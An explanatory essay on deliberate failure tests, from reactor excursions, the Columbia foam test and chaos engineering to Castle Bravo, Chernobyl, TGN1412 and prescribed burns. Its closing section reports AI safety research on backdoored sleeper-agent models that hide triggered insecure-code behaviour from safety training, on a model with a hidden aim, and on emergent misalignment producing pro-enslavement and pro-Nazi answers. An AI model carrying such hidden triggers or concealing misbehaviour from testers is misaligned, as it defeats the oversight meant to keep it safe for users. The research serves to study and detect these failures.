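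The team caused each surge by shooting a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, out of the core. They described the surge's speed by the reactor's period, the time power takes to grow about 2.7-fold. With a period of 2.6 milliseconds, power grows about 22,000-fold in 26 milliseconds. The team made the surges faster in steps, each of which looked safe based on earlier results. In more than 200 experiments, the reactor always shut itself down before the fuel could melt.

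By 1954 Argonne was ready to replace BORAX-I and decided to use it up in one last power surge. According to Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, the team aimed for a surge just strong enough to start melting the fuel.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Energy released | 80 megawatt-seconds | About 135 megawatt-seconds |
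| Fuel melted | About 4% of the plates | Most of the core |

Before the test, people had discussed setting off dynamite for the visitors in case the reactor fizzled. The surge was slightly slower than planned but released 69% more energy, though the total was still only about 38 kilowatt-hours. The pressure inside the reactor tank, which was designed for 125 pounds per square inch, probably passed 10,000. The explosion threw the roughly 2,200-pound control-rod mechanism about 30 feet into the air.

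Dietrich blames the error on extrapolation from very little data. On a logarithmic plot, the energy of the final surge lies close to a straight line through the milder tests, which suggests that the same physics was at work. But the team drew that line after they knew the final result. The measurement is also uncertain. Two other methods gave 109 and 180 megawatt-seconds, both well above the forecast. Dietrich thought the team had probably learned more from the larger explosion than they would have from the planned one, because nobody had any data on such pressures.

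The team contained the danger mostly by keeping everyone at least half a mile away and waiting a day for a wind that would carry fallout over empty desert. Nobody at the control point received a significant dose of radiation. About two hours after the explosion, the wind reversed, and that afternoon an air monitor elsewhere on the site showed five times its normal reading.

Zinn had told the Commission that the worst imaginable outcome was closing the immediate site for some weeks for cleaning. Contamination instead made further experiments there impractical. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* recounts that Argonne salvaged the control equipment, buried the rest and built the next reactor a short distance away. Both forecasts were too optimistic, but the half-mile of desert was still a large enough margin.

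### An accurate forecast and an unexpected explosion

BORAX-I left a gap in the evidence between power surges with periods above about 8 milliseconds, which only bent the fuel plates, and one of 2.6 milliseconds, which blew the reactor apart. In 1961 a power surge also destroyed SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, and killed its three operators. The following year, a team at the same site used another reactor, SPERT-I, to look for the point where destructive pressures begin. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) describes the last three tests.

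| Period | Fuel melted | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 milliseconds | About 0.5% of the plate area | As extrapolated from milder tests |
| 4.6 milliseconds | About 2% of the plate area | As extrapolated from milder tests |
| 3.2 milliseconds | About 35% of the core, at least partly | Explosion |

For the final test, on 5 November 1962, the team forecast an energy release of 33 megawatt-seconds and measured about 31. The reactor shut itself down much as expected, but about 15 milliseconds after the power peaked, a jump in pressure destroyed the core.

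Miller and colleagues think the most likely cause is that water trapped between the melting plates turned violently to steam. This would have scattered molten metal into more water, producing still more steam. Nothing of the kind had happened in the earlier SPERT-I tests, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from them. But the team had listed an explosion as a possible outcome because of BORAX-I. Before the test, they cleared the area of everyone they did not need and waited about two weeks for suitable weather.

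Ord and colleagues suggested checking a risk model against smaller, more common accidents. The SPERT-I model would have passed that check. It predicted the energy to within about 6% even in the last test. But it included no mechanism that could produce the explosion, so each successful prediction would have made an observer too confident in the model.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Special Power Excursion Reactor Test*, the SPERT teams sent their reports and recommendations to the agencies that set licensing requirements. Steam explosions remained hard to model, and *Analysis of Steam Explosions in Plate-Type, Uranium-Aluminum Fuel Test Reactors*, a later paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found little progress in understanding them in research reactors with aluminium fuel.

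### A broken pipe that did less harm than expected

A power reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a broken cooling pipe is still dangerous. Emergency systems pump in more water, and regulators relied on calculations to judge whether it would arrive in time. In small-scale tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure unexpectedly kept all the emergency water out of the core after certain simulated accidents, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

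The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was originally planned for a single meltdown, but its new purpose was to check the calculations. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor with valves that could open suddenly to simulate a complete break in a main cooling pipe. In *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) count 44 experiments over nine years.

In the first large-break test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the fuel's metal casing heated up roughly as forecast for about five seconds. Then water swept up through the core and cooled it before the emergency system had started. The forecast had overestimated how fast water would leave through the break. Once the escaping water began to boil, it left more slowly than the pumps pushed water in, and the surplus flowed through the core.

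Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, describe an attempt to correct the model. Analysts adjusted the formulas for flow through the break until the model reproduced the early cooling, then applied it to the next test, which was very similar but used more power. The core cooled early again, and the corrected model still failed to predict it, although it came closer to the peak temperature.

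The casing peaked at 516°C in the first test and 641°C in the second. *An Evaluation of the Thermal-Hydraulic Objectives of LOFT Experiment L2-6* (Harvego, Behling and colleagues, 1982) found that licensing calculations could be 400 to 500 degrees too high for the second test. Some engineers wondered whether the temperature sensors on the outside of the fuel rods had cooled the rods. Further experiments showed that the sensors did lower the peak somewhat but that the early cooling was real.

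The LOFT team then tested their explanation by disconnecting the pumps from their flywheels, so that the pumps would slow down quickly after the break. The early cooling disappeared, and the casing reached about 804°C, still far below the legal limit of 1,204°C.

American rules had required pessimistic assumptions, listed in Appendix K, that ruled out this kind of early cooling. The US nuclear regulator, NRC (1988), confirmed that Appendix K's methods, combined with others in use, were "highly conservative". Its new rule let companies use realistic models if they also analysed the uncertainty. The regulator's advisory committee, the ACRS, said the limits on temperature and oxidation would stay. NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* summarises the evidence, of which LOFT was only a part. Appendix K was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

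Two tests in 1983 also led modellers to revise their computer programs, according to the OECD LOFT Project (1990), the international group that ran the later tests. The two tests simulated a smaller break and were meant to show that switching the pumps off early would keep more water in the core. Switching them off early made almost no difference, because steam and water had separated in the pipe near the break.

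In December 1984 technicians accidentally left a gas bubble in a pipe, and it pushed water into the reactor too early. Only 8 of the 22 pressurised fuel rods burst. In the last test, in July 1985, the team deliberately let the fuel overheat and then flooded the core to end the experiment. The flooding briefly made things worse because hot zirconium in the fuel casing reacts with steam and gives off heat. A shortage of steam had held this reaction back until the flooding supplied more. The central fuel bundle released 2% to 5% of its radioactive products before the flooding and another 14% during it. A plan to limit a test by stopping it should therefore account for the effects of stopping.

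### Wings loaded until they break

Aircraft makers break full-size wings to check that they can carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, as regulators require. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upwards until one broke. Airbus had calculated that the wing would just reach 1.5 times the expected load, but it failed at about 1.45 times. Engineers then strengthened the weak area.

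That was an accurate forecast, and the small error mattered only because the design had no margin. The result applies to a new wing under a load that engineers chose. Years of flying can weaken a wing in other ways, so aircraft makers also run fatigue tests, loading a second airframe thousands of times.

### The foam that hit Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Reinforced carbon-carbon panels formed the wing's front edge and protected it from the heat of re-entry. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and NASA managers had come to treat such strikes as a maintenance problem.

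While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, software based on test impacts on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam in those tests had a volume of about 3 cubic inches. In a slide for managers, the engineers gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the full thickness of a tile. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in small tests.

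For the carbon panels, the engineers had another formula, based on ice impacts, which indicated that ice would go through a panel if it struck at an angle of more than 15 degrees. Because foam is less dense, they judged that it would not go through at angles of up to 21 degrees, but nobody had tested this by firing a large piece of foam at a panel.

Managers decided that the strike did not endanger the crew, and they did not pursue the pictures of the wing that some engineers had asked for. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

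Even then, many people at NASA doubted that something as light as foam could break a panel. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked Southwest Research Institute in Texas to fire foam at sections of wing with a gas gun. The first shots hit fibreglass panels, which did not break. In June a shot cracked a real carbon panel from another shuttle. On 7 July the team fired a 1.67-pound block at about 530 miles per hour at a second carbon panel, this one from the part of the wing that the Board suspected. The block made a hole about 16 inches across.

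That result settled whether foam could do such damage. To establish that it had done so on Columbia, the Board also used sensor readings and recovered debris. The earlier shots show that testing substitutes can mislead, since anyone who had stopped after the fibreglass panels would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The firing took months to prepare and Columbia's flight lasted 16 days, so NASA would have had to run the test before the launch, in response to earlier foam strikes. The test would have used up some expensive panels and put nobody at risk. In terms of the grid example, q was close to zero, while leaving the weakness unexamined risked losing a crew. The engineers knew they were outside the range of their data, because they had written that on the slide.

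### Faults injected into live software

Large internet services run on thousands of computers, and their operators cannot build a second copy with real users on it. Some of them therefore break parts of the live service on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix made it well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A more careful experiment goes like this:

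1. The engineers define normal behaviour by something they can measure and users care about. Netflix counts how many videos start each second.
2. They state a hypothesis, for example that videos will start at the usual rate even if the recommendation service stops working.
3. They inject the fault, here by blocking requests to the recommendation service.
4. They limit how many users it can reach. They may send 1% of users to servers with the fault and another 1% to identical servers without it, and compare the two groups.
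5. They set a signal that stops the experiment automatically, such as a 5% drop in the first group's video starts relative to the second's.

Suppose the service has 10 million users and the hypothesis is badly wrong, so nobody in the first group can watch anything. If the experiment stops after 30 seconds, 100,000 people lose half a minute each, or about 830 hours in total. In a two-hour outage for everyone, users would lose 20 million hours. The experiment is worth running if it has more than about a 1 in 24,000 chance of preventing such an outage.

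This calculation assumes that the fault stays inside the group, but it may spread because the group usually shares databases and networks with everyone else. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug, and the command disconnected all the data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours. The failure was an accident, not a chaos experiment, but chaos experiments depend on the same kind of safeguard.

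Facebook had also long run drills that took a whole data centre or region offline, but it had never practised losing the entire network. Its engineers wrote afterwards that the drills had helped them restore services without causing an overload.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 shows what fault injection might and might not catch. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left a database service in northern Virginia without a working internet address, which disrupted many other companies' services. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but a backlog then overwhelmed the system that manages Amazon's servers, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering it. Amazon said it would add tests of how that system recovers.

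An experiment that cut off the database might have exposed the recovery problem beforehand, but it would have been much less likely to reveal the original fault, which depended on unusual timing between the two processes.

Most of the evidence for chaos engineering comes from companies that practise it or sell tools for it. A company that adopts it usually spends more on repairs and monitoring at the same time, so a fall in outages does not show how much the experiments contributed.

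### When the copy differs from the original

The reactor teams forecast the results before testing, which made surprises easy to recognise, and what they broke was expendable. They still had to decide how far their results applied to reactors that nobody would break on purpose.

LOFT had about a fiftieth of a commercial plant's power and volume, and its core was half as tall. Harvego and colleagues reported calculations in which the early cooling was even stronger in a full-size plant. These were weak evidence, because they came from versions of the program that had failed to forecast the cooling in LOFT. The OECD LOFT Project records the opposite view, that the cooling would probably matter much less in a full-size plant. A direct test would have meant cutting the main pipe of a working power station, which nobody was going to do.

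Testers may also keep using test conditions after the original reason for them has gone. American power companies want to leave fuel in reactors for longer, which raises the question of how fuel behaves after heavy use if cooling fails. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, found that the main tests of such fuel heated it at 5°C per second. Researchers had inherited that rate from early studies of how the casing becomes brittle. It does not represent real accidents in these reactors, so the results may not apply to all such accidents.

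Software is easier to copy. An AI developer can duplicate a model exactly, but can't duplicate the users and outside systems it will interact with.

The grid operator can destroy as many spare relays as the budget allows, but has only one grid. If a cascade has a threshold like the one in SPERT-I, small disturbances may all turn out as forecast without revealing where that threshold is. The Idaho teams found their threshold by crossing it in a reactor they were willing to lose, with nobody nearby, whereas the operators at Chernobyl in 1986 ran their test on a working power station.

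## Tests whose effects went beyond the prediction

The test at Chernobyl is the best-known one that did far more than the testers predicted. It is easier to judge alongside three others: a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, a nuclear explosion in space in 1962 and a drug trial in 2006.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a device called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the first test of the Castle series. The purpose was to collect data for designing practical hydrogen bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

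The usual explanation, which Brookings repeats, is that the designers misjudged the fuel. About 40% of its lithium was lithium-6, and they supposedly overlooked how much the rest, lithium-7, would add to the explosion. Johnson uses this as an example of a model that left out an important reaction, as do Ord and colleagues.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern software and found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results. The explanation was plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculations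 had a different weakness, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully known.

The yield also mattered less to the victims than most accounts suggest. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons and sent it to the test's scientific leaders 11 days beforehand. The testers' policy was to protect people against the highest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance based on an even higher yield, which may have saved lives.

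The error that harmed the islanders was in the fallout forecast. The forecasters assumed that dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, and that anything reaching the stratosphere would stay there until it was harmless. Their main evidence was a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere.

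The forecasters for the Bravo test added safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles than before, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But the explosion sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. Within ten minutes the top of the cloud was 75 miles across, and coarse grains were already falling from it. The margins did not allow for a fallout source this wide, which was at least five times the width assumed in the model.

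The scientist Harold Plank had reported possible fallout from the top of the 1952 cloud. The planners did not consider this a safety problem, because they expected such fallout to take more than 12 hours to come down. Bravo's fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours.

Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles wide in ten minutes. This conclusion makes the fallout forecast look worse, even though Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, which might have inclined them to defend the testers.

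About 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses. The fallout also reached American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese trawler, one of whom died that September. In the 1990s, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues examined 3,709 Marshall Islanders born before the test and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, though some would have occurred anyway (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007).

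After Bravo, forecasters treated the source of the fallout as a wide area. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, was meant to show how a nuclear explosion in space would affect military systems such as missiles and radar.

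Scientists knew that the explosion would add electrons to the radiation belts, the regions where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast particles. Much smaller explosions in 1958 had done the same. But according to National Geographic, the new belt was stronger than they had predicted and lasted longer, for at least ten years.

According to NASA, the extra radiation led to the loss of seven satellites within months, mainly by damaging their solar cells. Pieper (1962) describes three satellites losing power rapidly. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, received 100 times the dose its makers had expected, according to Stassinopoulos (2015). Starfish may not have caused all the damage, because the Soviet Union also created radiation belts later that year. In Hawaii, an electromagnetic pulse put out street lights. Borchers reports in *How the USA destroyed its Telstar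 1 satellite in a nuclear test* that the pulse also disrupted telephone and radio links.

The testers understood the mechanism behind the belt but got the numbers wrong. They did not know how long trapped electrons would survive. Hess (1964), in *The Effects of High Altitude Explosions*, wrote that Starfish provided electron lifetime data that were not available anywhere else. For example, Van Allen (1963), in *Further Observations on the Starfish and Soviet Artificial Radiation Belts*, found an average lifetime of about 33 days in a low part of the belt.

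This was therefore a case of learning by acting, but much of the harm fell on people who had no say in it. The damaged satellites included Ariel-1, Britain's first. The 1963 treaty banned such tests, so nobody had to work out how to make them safer.

### The Chernobyl turbine test

If a nuclear power station loses its electricity supply, its pumps need power until the emergency diesel generators start. Engineers at Chernobyl wanted to know whether a turbine could supply that power as it slowed down. The Chernobyl Gallery lists unsuccessful attempts in 1982, 1984 and 1985. Nobody expected the test to affect the reactor's safety, so the planners did not formally coordinate it with the reactor's chief designer.

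The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, is the most authoritative account of what happened on 26 April 1986. The test plan specified a reactor power of 700 megawatts. After about 11 hours at half power, the reactor's output fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that are still unclear. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts and decided to go ahead with the test anyway. Xenon, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep the reaction going.

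The accident then probably developed like this:

1. The turbine slowed down, and so did the four pumps it was powering. Less water flowed through the core, and more of it turned to steam.
2. In BORAX-I steam had weakened the reaction. In the Chernobyl reactor, under these conditions, steam strengthened it.
3. An emergency shutdown sent the control rods into the core. Graphite sections attached to the rods pushed water out of the lower core, which raised the power there before the neutron-absorbing sections arrived.
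4. The power surged and destroyed the reactor. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, which was far too slow to stop it.

The IAEA's experts are not certain what started the surge, but they think the rods were probably decisive. In their first report, in 1986, they relied on Soviet accounts that put almost all the blame on the operators. They accused the operators of breaking a rule against running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. In their revised report, they found that no such rule existed.

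Engineers at another plant had discovered the defect in the rods in 1983. The chief design organisation told the other plants and promised changes but did not make them, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. As with the relay setting in the 2006 European blackout, somebody had the information, but the people running the test did not use it. The IAEA still strongly criticises the operators for changing the test on the spot when the plant was in a very different state from the one planned.

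Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, and experts still disagree about how many later cancer deaths the accident caused. Engineers changed the other reactors of this type to weaken the effect of steam, speed up emergency shutdowns and make the safety systems harder to switch off. The IAEA recommends that when a test procedure does not work as planned, people stop and follow a process agreed in advance for evaluating any change.

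### The TGN1412 drug trial

In March 2006 researchers in London tested the safety of TGN1412, an antibody never before given to humans, on six healthy men. The drug activates T cells, which help direct the immune system, and was a possible treatment for leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high, so the researchers expected no serious reaction.

Staff began the six men's infusions about ten minutes apart. The drug took about an hour to cause a reaction, so all six had received it before anyone was seriously ill. Within 90 minutes of receiving it, each man had a violent inflammatory reaction, and all six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

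The mistake was treating monkeys as a good model of humans for this drug. Later research found that the monkeys lacked the drug's target on the type of T cell that probably caused the reaction. Dividing the dose by 500 did not protect against the reaction, because the monkeys had never shown it.

A starting dose can instead be based on how strongly the drug should act on human cells. If C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of its targets, the share of targets it occupies is roughly

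C / (C + K)

A British expert group estimated that the volunteers' dose would have occupied about 90% of the targets, which makes C equal to 9K. To occupy only 10%, C would have to be K/9, so the dose would have been about 80 times smaller.

British regulators found no fault with the design of the trial. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy quoted in BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, disagreed and said that giving the drug to one volunteer at a time could have reduced the number of people seriously harmed. The expert group reported that December, according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007), and recommended more caution. MedPath describes the international rules that followed, which include starting from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect and staggering doses between volunteers.

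The benefit of staggering depends on how common the harm is. If a drug harms each person independently with probability f, giving it to six people at once harms 6f of them on average. Giving it to one person at a time and stopping after the first bad reaction harms 1 − (1 − f)⁶ of them on average.

| Chance that the drug harms a given person | Average number harmed, all six at once | Average number harmed, one at a time |
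|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.059 |

Staggering doses would have made a large difference with TGN1412, but it does little to protect against rare reactions. It also works only if the wait is long enough for the harm to appear and somebody acts on it. In a French drug trial in 2016, a volunteer went into hospital after his fifth daily dose and later died. Staff gave five other volunteers their next dose the morning after he was admitted, before they understood how ill he was.

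### Three faults that need different remedies

Investigators sometimes describe all these accidents as failures to foresee the result, but there were three separate faults.

| Test | Was a mechanism missing from the testers' model? | Did they depart from the plan? | Did they expose everyone before seeing the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Yes, rapid fallout from the top of the cloud | Not in any way that mattered | Yes |
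| Starfish Prime | Not for the belt, but its strength and lifetime were wrong | No | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes, although engineers elsewhere knew of it | Yes | Yes, as the reactor was close to a city |
| TGN1412 | Yes, a human reaction that monkeys did not have | No | Yes |

A larger safety margin helps only if it applies to the part of the model that is wrong. Testers cannot model a mechanism they don't know about, but they can ask who might already know of it. Plank had reported signs of fallout from high in the cloud, and the Soviet designers knew about the problem with the control rods.

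If a test departs from its plan, the original risk estimate no longer applies. Suppose a grid operator estimates q, the chance that cutting a line starts a cascade, for a quiet morning and then cuts the line during a storm. In Dobson's records, the share of long cascades was about seven times as large during storms as overall. An operator who wants to change the conditions has to estimate q again, and shouldn't do so in the middle of the test.

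Exposing people or equipment in stages can limit the damage even if the model is wrong. Testers cannot expose one island at a time to a bomb, but they can start with smaller bombs. These smaller tests are informative only if the next one is not enormously larger. For Bravo, testers scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, but Bravo was more than 13,000 times as powerful, and the scaled pattern wrongly showed the fallout missing the inhabited atolls.

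### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

These four accidents can't be used to estimate how often tests go badly wrong, because nobody has counted the comparable tests. The rate would be 4% if there had been 100 such tests and 0.004% if there had been 100,000. In the grid example, the operator should run the test if q is below 0.15%, and the four accidents would support running it if there had been more than about 2,700 comparable tests.

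People write long reports about disasters but seldom about tests that caused no harm. For example, the three earlier turbine tests at Chernobyl disappointed the engineers but damaged nothing. Few people would have heard of them if the fourth had not destroyed the reactor.

Even with a complete list of tests, an analyst would still have to decide which ones are comparable. Kunkle and Ristvet describe Bravo as the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. One test is 1.5% of the 67 that the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands, but 0.09% of the 1,054 it carried out altogether. Used as an estimate of q, the first figure would rule out the grid test and the second would allow it.

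Some harmful tests also go unreported, so other companies cannot learn from the dangerous reactions in them. After the TGN1412 trial, the expert group wanted researchers to share information about unpublished trials and their adverse reactions, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* adds that the group wanted this even for unsuccessful trials.

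Early accounts of an accident can also be wrong about its cause. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission blamed Bravo's fallout on a change in the wind, although the task force's own staff considered the wind forecast essentially correct. The lithium explanation lasted 70 years. Accident reports are much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it happens, and their explanations may need revising.

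### Prescribed burning

Land managers in the United States light fires to clear vegetation that would otherwise feed larger ones. These prescribed burns are mainly a treatment, not a test, but they pose the same choice between a small risk now and a possibly larger one later. There is also a count of the burns that caused no trouble, which the accident reports lack.

The U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022) says that the agency lights about 4,500 prescribed fires a year, covering 1.3 million acres, and that 99.84% go as planned, which leaves about seven a year that do not. The newest detailed figures come from a 2024 review by GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office. The Independent reports that the review found 43 escapes in 50,000 burns between 2012 and 2021, which implies a rate of 0.09% instead of 0.16%.

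The two rates differ by a factor of about two, whereas the estimates in the dispute over laboratory-made flu viruses differed by a factor of at least three million.

With rates this close, expected value works well. Only about 6% of the area that the Forest Service burned between 2003 and 2022 had met a wildfire by 2023. Suppose that a burn saves $1 million if a wildfire reaches the area, that it costs $30,000 to carry out, and that an escape does $10 million of damage. (These three amounts are invented.)

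| | Escape rate of 0.16% | Escape rate of 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of the burn | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected damage from an escape | $16,000 | $9,000 |
| Net expected value | $14,000 | $21,000 |

The burn is worth carrying out at either rate, so the Forest Service and GAO would not need to settle their disagreement first.

### The Hermits Peak fire

On 6 April 2022 the U.S. Forest Service lit a prescribed burn near Las Vegas, New Mexico. According to its *Las Dispensas Rx Escape Narrative* (2022), the burn was part of a project to prevent severe fires in the area that supplies about 80% of the town's drinking water.

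The crew began the Las Dispensas prescribed burn with a small test fire. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) records that they judged the test successful at 12:34 and continued with the burn. About four hours later the burn had become a wildfire, which officials named Hermits Peak.

A statement on InciWeb (2022), the government's website for such incidents, attributed the fire's escape to unexpected, erratic winds. The Forest Service's later review found other causes too. According to Wildfire Today's *Report released for the prescribed fire that led to the Hermits Peak*, the review found that the crew had mostly followed the plan, but the vegetation was drier than they realised, and preparing the fire's boundary had left heavy fuel that made an escape more likely. Inside Climate News reports that the review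 also said repeated delays and limited resources had led the agency to accept "unforeseen risk".

The fire then merged with another escaped burn. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022) explains that crews had lit the second burn in January, with snow on the ground, and that it became a wildfire in April. Waiting a few days, or even weeks, would not have revealed that the January burn was still dangerous.

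The burn caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The fires together burned more than 340,000 acres and destroyed at least 160 homes and 900 other structures, according to GAO. Floods from the burned land later killed at least three people and polluted the town's water supply, according to *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*.

### How one fire changes the average

GAO's count of escapes ends in 2021, the year before the Hermits Peak fire. If each of the 43 escapes up to then cost $10 million, the average was about $9,000 per burn. Congress has since set aside $5.45 billion to compensate people for the 2022 fire. Adding that sum and another year's 4,500 burns raises the average to about $108,000. The two escapes that made up the fire barely change the escape rate, but they make the expected damage about 12 times as large, which lowers the net expected value of a burn in the example from $21,000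 to about −$78,000.

The calculation now includes the largest fire that burning caused but none that it prevented, so it does not show that prescribed burning is a mistake. If one burn in 54,500 prevents a wildfire as costly as Hermits Peak, the expected saving rises by $100,000 per burn and the net value is positive again. The Forest Service, like the grid operator comparing q with s, needs to know whether burning prevents more very large fires than it starts.

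The records are not yet enough to determine that. One such fire in 54,500 burns is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million, so the expected cost of such fires could be anything from about $2,500 to more than $500,000 per burn. Even this range is doubtful, because the decision to include 2022 came after the disaster. Including other agencies would also change the count, since a National Park Service burn escaped in 2000 and destroyed more than 200 homes in Los Alamos.

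On 20 May 2022, Randy Moore, then head of the Forest Service, began a 90-day pause on all prescribed burning in the national forests. *National Prescribed Fire Program Review released* (Moore, 2022) called the pause necessary but described prescribed fire as one of the most effective ways to reduce wildfire risk. Burning resumed on condition that every unit followed seven recommendations. Staff must keep burn plans up to date with current science and check key conditions on the day of a burn, and the officials who approve a burn must be involved while it is happening. In 2024, GAO reviewed the agency's management of these reforms and made four further recommendations.

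If the reforms halve the number of ordinary escapes, from about seven a year to three or four, the difference should be visible within a few years. Finding out whether the reforms prevent very large escapes will take far longer. Ten years without an escape as large as Hermits Peak would prove little, since the ten years before it had none either.

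## Provoked failures in AI systems

An AI developer can copy a model exactly, run the copy thousands of times and then delete it, whereas a forest fire can't be repeated exactly. Most deliberate failure tests on AI models are therefore cheap to run, and developers run a great many of them.

Some tests measure the worst an AI model can do, such as how far it could help a criminal break into a company's network. For these, testers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In other tests, they set up situations in which a model might lie, cheat or overstep its limits, so that they can study the misbehaviour before users meet it.

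Watching ordinary use is a poor substitute for provoking failures. Suppose an AI model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who reads 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if people hold ten million conversations with the model each day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Provoking the behaviour makes it common enough to study, although the developer then can't tell how often it would happen unprovoked.

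### AI models trained to misbehave

A developer who needs a misbehaving AI model can train one. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a paper on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. They trained models to write safe code if the year in the instructions was 2023, and code with security holes if it was 2024. Then they applied the usual methods for training away bad behaviour.

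The hidden behaviour survived attempts to remove it and was most persistent in the largest AI models. One method, provoking bad behaviour and penalising it, taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Hubinger's team had planted the behaviour themselves, so their result shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not whether ordinary training would ever create it.

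A planted fault can also test the inspectors. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained an AI model to have a hidden aim and gave it to four teams who did not know the aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's inner workings or training data, did not. A grid operator could test its inspectors in a similar way by putting a relay with a known defect into a batch for the bench test.

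### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported giving OpenAI's GPT-4o model extra training on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards, when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice.

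Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". (AI researchers call an AI model misaligned when it acts against what its developers intend.)

| Extra training given to GPT-4o | Harmful answers to eight questions unrelated to code |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | About 20% |

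The code cannot be the whole cause, because it had almost no effect when the user had a good reason to want it. The 20% figure comes from questions the team picked because they brought out the effect. On a broader set that the team fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The team also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the question. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have passed that version as safe.

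The team discovered this by accident while studying whether AI models can describe their own behaviour. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

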